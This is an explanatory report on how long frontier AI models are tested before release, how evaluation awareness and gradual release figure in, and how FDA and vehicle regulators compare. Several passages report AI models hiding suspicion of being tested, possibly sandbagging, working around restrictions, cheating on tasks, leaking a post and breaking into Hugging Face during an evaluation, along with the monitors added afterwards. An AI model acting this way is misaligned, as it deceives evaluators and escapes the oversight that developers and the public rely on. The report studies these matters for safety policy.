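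Researchers can examine the patterns of activity inside a model for signs that it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic found some unexpressed suspicion in Mythos 5.1, but few signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

### The case for releasing gradually

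Developers conclude that testing has to continue after release. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that a company should first give a new model to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. It did this with the long-running model. After the incidents, it paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

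The argument is strong for faults that someone will notice and that the company can undo. Real use involves a wider variety of long tasks, odd requests and badly configured computers than any test team could invent. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and they would also have to recreate the right circumstances.

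It is weaker when the harm can't be reversed. OpenAI quickly took down its model's post on GitHub, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This leak did no damage and arguably did some good. If the model had published a customer's data or a method for making a weapon, taking the post down an hour later would not have helped much. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't withdraw the copies people already have.

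Gradual release also depends on tests, because only they can establish that the first stage is safe enough to begin. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely, since employees' computers are connected to the company's most sensitive systems. The company that runs the monitoring also decides what counts as serious and when to resume, just as it decided which tests to run.

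## How do release deadlines affect the time spent on testing?

Outside testers of the leading general-purpose models now usually get between three working days and three weeks with a model before its release. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Companies rarely publish how long their own staff spend on tests, so most of the evidence is about outside testers, whose reports often give the dates of their access.

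### From six months to a few days

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times for an April 2025 report that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies one of the models as o3 and adds that the people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. They attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

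Published documents support part of this account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. For GPT-4o, red-teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, but the company launched the model on 13 May, about ten weeks into the sixteen weeks of testing. That September, METR had six days to test o1-preview.

The table lists the publicly available testing times. Most come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that ends in April 2026. An AI model did the research, and the compilation's editor spot-checked it. The survey figures are companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute, and the last row comes from Anthropic's September system card. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

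| Model and release | Time before release | Who had it | Source | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 6 months | All testers together | Financial Times | Press report |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Unnamed groups | Technical report | Stated, without a figure |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 10 weeks | All red-teamers together | System card | Inferred |
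| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 12 days and 6 days | METR | METR | Calculated from stated dates |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR | System card | Stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 1 week of work | METR | METR | Stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks | METR | System card; METR | Stated, but the sources differ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 3 to 5 weeks | Unnamed | Survey, 2025 | Stated as a range |
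| Grok 4, July 2025 | Over 5 weeks | Unnamed | Survey, 2025 | Stated as a range |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | METR | METR | Stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Under 7 days | UK AISI | System card | Inferred |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR | METR | Stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days; 1 week | UK AISI; CAISI | System card | Stated |
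| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days; 1 week | UK AISI; CAISI | System card | Stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unnamed | Survey, 2026 | Stated as a range |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days; 2 to 3 weeks | SecureBio; unnamed | System card; survey, 2026 | Calculated from stated dates; stated as a range |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days | METR | System card | Stated |

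Comparing the first row with the later ones exaggerates the fall in testing time, because the six months for GPT-4 cover everyone's testing from start to finish, whereas most of the later figures cover one organisation's access. The press report and the company's document differ on o3, but they could both be right, since METR had two or three weeks with the model and the newspaper's sources may have belonged to groups that had less.

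Testing times have risen and fallen since the autumn of 2024, with no steady trend. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are exceptions to the pattern of one- and two-week tests. Opus 4.6 had the shortest time in the table, although Anthropic otherwise tests a great deal. Anthropic itself described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". METR had longer with Mythos 5.1.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most test methods. Of the models in the table that were released after the code, only GPT-5 may have met that figure, and only if METR kept its access until release day.

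### What the companies themselves report

The Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index asked companies for the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both chose "more than two weeks", an option that covered up to three weeks. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any outside tests before release.

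In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, from late 2025, OpenAI gave the same answer, Google reported three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Google's testers seem to have had less time with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though two answers from one company don't establish a trend. The question covers only the longest access, so the answers don't show how much time other testers had. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 are consistent with OpenAI's answer.

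Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often share one connection to the model, which accepts a limited number of requests, so they reach the limit before they can finish a large test. This is consistent with the survey, in which OpenAI, Google and Meta said they limited outsiders' use, though with higher limits than for customers.

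Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short access on companies granting it voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who depends on a company for access to its next model is in a weak position to demand more time with the current one.

### Days, hours and coverage

The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of the amount of work, because team sizes differ. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 amount to nearly two weeks of full-time work for one person. For GPT-5, Microsoft had more than 70 experts red teaming over several weeks. Seventy people working on a model for one week would supply 350 working days, compared with 20 from one person working the full 20 business days.

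Extra time also does not help a testing organization that has no staff available. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

Long access also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the right things. Two months of testing for offensive language, for example, would not show whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. xAI reported the longest access of any company in the 2025 survey, but did not name its testers. In the 2026 index, the institute complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

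A short testing time is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how thorough the testing was. Comparing the thoroughness of tests properly would require the number of testers, their hours, the number of runs and the risks they covered. System cards usually give some of this information, but seldom all of it for the same test.

### What goes missing when time is short

Outside testers who have only a few days with a model can try basic prompts and attacks, which may uncover obvious weaknesses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that they need longer to design tests, adapt them to the model, fix bugs in their own software and then run the tests properly. The paper also acknowledges that longer access requires more supervision by the company and may delay the release.

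When time is short, the tests easiest to drop are those that still have to be developed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A reader who knew only that Apollo had access might have assumed that it had given one. This is the clearest documented case of a deadline removing a test altogether.

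Cost can also delay a new test. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

Deadlines also limit how many times a tester can repeat a test, especially when the model works on a task for hours. Suppose each run takes ten hours and the tester's access allows five runs at once. The tester can complete 84 runs in one week and 336 in four. If the model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of never seeing it is 43% after one week (0.99⁸⁴) and about 3% after four (0.99³³⁶). With 20 runs at once, the tester could complete all 336 in one week, so a company that insists on its launch date can make up for some of the lost time by raising the limit on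 simultaneous runs.

Testers who start with an early version of a model have more time, but the developer may keep training it, and the final version is usually ready only shortly before launch. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided both early versions and the final candidates, which is a sensible compromise as long as testers have time to repeat their main tests on the final candidates. In the survey, Google said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, while Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested.

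Developers also need time to fix the faults that testing finds. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, and finished testing the o1 models three days before their release. That may be long enough to adjust a filter or add a warning to the system card, but retraining a model and testing it again would be difficult. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before the assessors publish them. Users would benefit if OpenAI also allowed time for fixes before launch.

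### Do modern tests need less time?

Automation shortens some kinds of testing but not others. Automated tests that use fixed sets of questions take hours where human testers once took months. A company can run thousands of these questions overnight, so this testing needn't take as long as it did in 2022. But many of these tests are now too easy for the newest models. Automation doesn't shorten a task that takes a model a whole day, and someone still has to read the records to see whether the model solved the problem or cheated. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat, so reviewers have to read the records more closely than they used to.

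Developers can also say that a small update needs less testing. This is reasonable when the change really is small, and repeating every trial with human volunteers for each minor version would waste the testers' time. Google applies a version of this rule. Under its safety framework, it regards Gemini 3.0 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its last "new" flagship model. But a version number is a marketing decision. Opus 4.6 sounds like a slight revision of Opus 4.5, yet Apollo needed new experiments for it. A developer has to run fairly broad tests before it knows that an update is small.

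The best reply is that testing goes on throughout development, so the last few days before launch are only the end of a long process. Outsiders see little of that process, so a table of their access times surely understates the total time spent on testing. Some testers think the launch is the wrong moment to focus on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

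However, this is an argument for starting outside tests sooner, and companies don't always do so. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after many of its teams were already using the model, while Meta said that they finished before that point. Continuous testing also has no obvious minimum, so a company can claim to test all the time and still start using each new version after an afternoon of testing.

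annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to combine continuous testing with a fixed period. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor. It could keep training the model, but could not use that version internally for anything except safety tests until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Because the fingerprint identifies one exact version, the developer couldn't count days spent on an earlier model. The proposal fixes only the calendar time, though. A developer could let the ten days pass with a handful of tests, unless the auditor also checks the work.

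### When companies have slowed down

Developers sometimes accept a delay. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 and did not release Fable 5, a model of similar ability with safeguards, to the public until 9 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The Hugging Face break-in led to further pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies strengthened their monitoring. OpenAI's new system alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stops it automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the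 industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. His complaint is fair, since both companies chose how long to pause and acted only after something had gone wrong.

Developers' commitments make such pauses even less predictable, because some now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model that crossed certain danger thresholds. It now promises instead to apply safeguards and publish evaluations because, as PC Gamer quotes it, the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies recently supported an industry-wide pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

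Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which all the companies may be better off if everyone slows down, but each falls behind if it slows down alone. This reasoning may be correct, and it implies that a company's testing time can depend on its least careful rival.

In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model on its own. It put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, presents this and other measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining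 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also mentions paused launches and outside evaluators with access like that of employees.

None of this automatically gives testers more time with a finished model. A company can start training six weeks late and still rush the tests at the end. Paused launches and embedded evaluators are more likely to help, as is an experimental Anthropic rule. Under that rule, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. But the rule blocks only that use, and it doesn't set how much testing must happen in those 14 days.

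Estimates of the effect cover when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how good the tests are. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, probably because research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as progress accelerated, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts have wide uncertainty.

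Critics want much longer delays. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was just a natural gap between two rounds of training, which outsiders can't yet rule out.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has now accepted a delay of that length before training begins. Giving METR the EU code's 20 business days with Mythos 5.1, instead of 10, would have taken two more weeks, a third of that delay.

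## How thoroughly are AI medical devices and driving systems tested before sale?

In the United States, most AI medical devices need a regulator's permission before they can be sold, but cars don't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Car makers have certified their own compliance with federal safety standards since the late 1960s. In both sectors the maker produces most of the evidence, so the main difference is whether an official reads it before the product goes on sale.

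### The 510(k) route

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, which takes its name from a section of the law and is meant for products of moderate risk. A company that sells software for spotting possible brain bleeds on scans, so that radiologists look at those scans first, would go through these steps:

1. The company chooses a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale that has the same intended use.
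2. It tests its own software, typically on stored scans that specialists have labelled, and compares the software with the predicate.
3. It sends the FDA a file with the comparison and the test results, including a summary for the public.
4. FDA reviewers read the file. If they find gaps, they put it on hold and ask for more.
5. If they conclude that the software is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate in its intended use, technology and performance, the FDA clears it for sale.

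The consultancy Innolitics counted 295 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, with a median clearance time of 142 days. The FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, a triage program from the Australian company Harrison.ai, in 95 days (FDA, 2026).

Equivalence is a relative standard, so a new device can be equivalent to its predicate even if neither is very good. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that the predicate may also have been cleared without rigorous clinical tests. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way can be traced back to devices that contained no AI.

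A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a stricter process called "De Novo" review. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which is also stricter and requires the maker to supply clinical evidence. Few AI products take either route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 devices had come through the 510(k) route, 22 through De Novo review and 2 through premarket approval.

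### What the files contain

Outsiders can't read the full files, so researchers work from the public summaries. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, and Windecker and colleagues covered 903 devices up to August 2024. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search of a public register for clinical trials of every device authorised up to December 2025.

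| Evidence | Devices for which the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Any clinical performance study | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| A study stated to be prospective, including randomised trials | 53 of 903 (6%) |
| Number of patients or cases | 323 of 691 (47%), median 300 |
| Number of test sites | 127 of 691 (18%), median 4 |
| Separate information for men and women | 145 of 903 (16%) |
| Separate results by race or ethnicity | 17 of 691 (2%) |
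| A registered trial | 34 of 1,357 (3%) |
| A registered trial of effects on patients' health | 3 of 1,357 (0.2%) |

In a prospective study, researchers plan the test before collecting the cases, which makes it harder to leave out difficult ones. They can also observe how doctors use the software. A retrospective study uses existing records, so it can't show whether a tired radiologist will rely on the software too much.

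Samples of 300 are small for many purposes. If 30 of the 300 patients have the disease and the software finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 90%, but the true figure could be from about 74% to 97%. Makers can narrow that range by including a larger share of patients with the disease than a hospital would normally see, but the subgroups will still be small.

These figures partly measure what companies disclose. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may omit data the FDA saw, though they expect it to contain most of the evidence on safety and efficacy. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA summaries, so they will have missed any that weren't linked. The firmest number comes from Windecker and colleagues, who found that the summaries for 218 devices (24%) explicitly stated that no clinical performance study had been done.

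Not all of those devices needed a trial. A program that removes noise from an image can go through most of its testing on a bench, and requiring a trial that measures survival would be excessive. Such a trial is much easier to justify when software suggests who has cancer. Yet only three of the 1,059 radiology devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted had a registered trial.

Independent researchers later fill some of the gaps, but they also rarely break down their results by patient group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of 545 validation studies of radiology products, found that only 77 gave both the size of a patient group and the product's performance for it.

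Lin and colleagues found that 19% of summaries from 2021 onwards reported a check for demographic bias, up from 3% before, but the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

### Do poorly tested devices cause more trouble?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether devices with less testing had more problems after sale. They matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and grouped them by the validation reported in their public summaries: none, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial.

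Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

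The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports of validation, missed software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls, and could follow devices cleared after 2022 for only a short time.

A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had collected, of which 43 had been recalled. The raw figures look much like the earlier result:

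| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated not to exist | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of the difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information on a study had a 39% higher recall rate, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to more than three times as high. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the modeled risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

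Hardware probably explains part of the change. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, such as scanners, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Scanners have cables, batteries and moving parts, and a clinical study of image reading would not have found the cracked probe handle or the faulty locking mechanism among the recalls that Lin and colleagues list. If makers of scanners also publish fewer clinical studies, missing studies would look more dangerous than they are.

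But the later analysis may err in the opposite direction, because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after the sale. Poor testing could cause those problems, which then lead to a recall, so adjusting for them would hide some of the harm from poor testing. Together, the two studies make it likely that untested devices fail more often, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much more often.

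Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner, which would fit the effect of deadlines on AI models. A more mundane possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and more machinery, and so have more chances to discover a fault.

Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that a gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't count as a reportable event in the FDA's database. A program that misses slightly more tumours each year as hospitals replace their scanners could therefore stay on sale without being reported.

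### Updating a device without a new review

The FDA reviews one version of a device, and the maker then normally keeps the model fixed. Significant changes generally require a new submission. This requirement protects patients from careless updates, but it also discourages makers from correcting a model whose performance has declined.

In 2022 Congress created a way around this. A maker can now include a *predetermined change control plan* in its submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker may later carry out the changes it describes without another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance from August 2025, is the current version for AI. It is not binding. The plan has three parts, as summarised in *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance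 monitoring*:

- a description of the intended modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

An authorised plan doesn't let a model keep learning by itself, and it doesn't cover a new medical purpose or an unrestricted replacement of the model.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease from scans, shows how a plan works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient in the test data could also appear in the training data, and the developers had to compare the two versions' results for subgroups. This is quite a demanding test, and the maker had to accept its terms before knowing how the update would perform.

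A device maker needs an outside reviewer to approve its plan, unlike the developer of a hiring tool under the EU AI Act. A vague plan should therefore be less likely to pass, although the FDA reviews only the plan and not each update.

So far, few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 of 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The public record showed all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans. Use is growing, as Innolitics counted 30 plans among the 295 devices cleared in 2025, or about 10%.

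Generative AI will be harder to fit into such a plan because a chatbot can produce an unlimited range of answers. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before and after sale, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500.

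### US cars: certification without approval

No US official has to approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies, on a label attached to each vehicle, that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then tests some vehicles and investigates suspected defects. Since 2000, manufacturers have also had to send the agency early warnings of possible defects, including reports of safety recalls abroad.

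These standards set specific tests for brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection, so a carmaker has much less freedom than the developer of a hiring tool under the EU AI Act. But they were written for cars with human drivers, and none of them tests how well software drives in ordinary traffic. Deka and Sarkar report that NHTSA issued notices in 2026 to adapt standards 102 and 135 to automated driving, and that both changes were still proposals in July. Standard 102 covers gear selection and standard 135 covers brakes, so even the revised versions would not test how well a car's software handles a junction.

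A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, with a compliance date in September 2029, is the nearest thing to a driving test. It requires a car on a test track to brake by itself for a vehicle ahead and for pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark. This is a useful test of one reaction in a few set situations, but it doesn't cover other things a robotaxi has to do, such as merging, giving way, reading a police officer's gestures and deciding what to do about a double-parked van.

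A company can therefore comply with every federal standard and still sell software that drives badly. Some states require permits for driverless cars, but at the federal level NHTSA mostly learns about poor driving after it happens. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. They don't have to report the distance driven, so a company with 50 reported crashes may be safer than one with 5.

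In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo changed the software and later recalled it in 444 vehicles. Few people would have thought to include this situation in a standard, but a tester with a large collection of towing scenes might have found the fault.

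The other, more serious case began in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. A regulator depends on the company's honesty whether it relies on crash reports or test reports.

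### Type approval in Europe

European countries check a representative vehicle before the model goes on sale. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority in one country, and a designated laboratory, called a technical service, carries out the prescribed tests or witnesses them. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, the other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the result. The authority must also satisfy itself that production cars will match the approved type, and EU law requires it to keep checking samples afterwards.

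UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The technical service checks whether the car stays in its lane, stops for an obstacle and copes with another vehicle cutting in. Under the regulation's guidance, the system should avoid any cut-in collision that a careful human driver could have avoided, assuming that driver needs a little over a second to notice the danger and start braking.

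Fully driverless vehicles are harder to test because they have to handle more kinds of situations. A 2022 EU regulation combines tests on tracks and public roads with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety analysis and management. The authority can't repeat millions of simulated miles, so it has to judge whether the manufacturer chose sensible scenarios and whether its simulator resembles real traffic. On those points, type approval is closer to the FDA's review of a file.

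This procedure does not necessarily make European roads safer. Strict approval can keep a bad system off the road, but it can also delay one that drives better than people do. Far more robotaxis operate in American cities, and much of what is known about their faults comes from there.

### What does prior review add?

In December 2025 the FDA gave notice of a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) premarket review, in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025). The petition, submitted on behalf of Harrison.ai, would have let companies that already held a clearance assess the risks of later products themselves and monitor them after sale, which is in effect self-certification.

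On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's strongest evidence. Over several years, reviewers had put on hold every file they eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Each hold was partly due to deficiencies in the test methods or results, although many of the companies already sold a similar product.

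A hold doesn't prove a device was dangerous. Some companies may have explained a sound test badly, and others may have submitted files with little detail because they expected questions anyway. The FDA was also defending its own role, and it chose the product code. Still, if reviewers wanted a shortcoming corrected in every file, experience alone doesn't make companies test well, and without the review some of those products would probably have gone on sale with weaker evidence.

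The petition also argued that radiologists readily notice when the software goes wrong. The FDA replied that they often can't, because the true diagnosis may not be known yet. When a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it was a false alarm. Faults in an AI device are therefore harder to notice than faults in a coffee maker, which weakens any plan that relies on users to report them.

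Reviewers can't easily detect a falsified test, though they can ask for a better one. The American cases in Deka and Sarkar's collection of documentation failures, Volkswagen and Hyundai/Kia, concerned emissions, for which US law does require approval before sale. After the Japanese scandals, the transport ministry added tests on samples of production cars from April 2026 to rely less on what manufacturers submit.

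A review is also only as demanding as the requirement it enforces. FDA reviewers ask whether a device is equivalent to an older one, so they can clear it with data from four hospitals or without a prospective trial. If NHTSA had to approve cars under its present standards, it would see a lot of evidence about brakes and almost none about how the software handles a junction. Adding a driving test to those standards would probably improve safety more than requiring approval without one, even if manufacturers still certified the results themselves.

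For medical devices, Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances suit software that is useful now but has been tested on only a few hundred patients. A hospital could start using the software, and the maker would have to show by a deadline that it works on other scanners and patients, or lose its licence to sell it.

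## Why would a self-certifying developer test more than the minimum?

A developer has a financial reason to keep testing as long as another day of tests saves it more than the day costs. Harm to other people enters this calculation only if it costs the company money through lawsuits, fines, recalls or lost customers. A small model with invented numbers shows how much testing to expect from a company that decides this way, and what penalty would lead it to test more.

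### A model of the decision

A company is about to release an AI product that may contain a serious defect. It tests for *t* days at a cost of *c* a day, which covers staff, computing and the sales it loses by launching later. The chance that the product has the defect is *p* before testing and *p*·exp(−*kt*) after *t* days. The number *k* stands for the quality of the tests. At *k* = 0.1, each day removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. If the defect survives, it does harm *H*, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm. Its expected cost is

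*ct* + *p*·exp(−*kt*)·*sH*

The first part grows by the same amount every day, while the second shrinks more and more slowly. The company should stop when one more day would save exactly what it costs, which happens when *kpsH*·exp(−*kt*) = *c*. Solving for *t* gives the best testing time:

*t* = (1/*k*)·ln(*kpsH*/*c*)

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *k* = 0.1, *H* = €100 million, *s* = 0.25 and *c* = €0.2 million. The fraction in the logarithm is then 2.5, and the company tests for about 9 days.

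| Case | Best testing time for the company | Chance that the defect survives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 9 days | 8% |
| The company bears all the harm | 23 days | 2% |
| Each day costs twice as much | 2 days | 16% |
| The company bears a tenth of the harm or less | None | 20% |

Testing for 23 days would be best for society as a whole. Testing costs and expected harm would then total €6.6 million, compared with €9.8 million after 9 days, of which other people bear €6 million. Testing beyond 23 days would cost more than the harm it prevents, so even a company that had to pay for all the testing and harm would stop there.

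Doubling the company's share of the harm lengthens testing by about 7 days, and doubling the daily cost of delay shortens it by the same amount. If lawmakers doubled a company's liability while a race with competitors doubled its cost of delay, the company would test for exactly as long as before.

A developer can easily end up paying for only a small share of the harm its product causes. Job applicants rarely find out that they missed an interview because of a faulty ranking, so few of them sue. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, which limits its losses from a very large accident however strict the law is.

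### How likely must detection be?

If a rule required 23 days of testing, the company would spend €2.77 million more on tests and reduce its expected losses by €1.5 million, so complying would cost it a net €1.27 million.

The EU AI Act's €15 million fine for breaching a developer's duties has an expected cost above €1.27 million only if the authorities catch more than about 8.5% of violations. If they usually impose €3 million, they have to catch about 42%.

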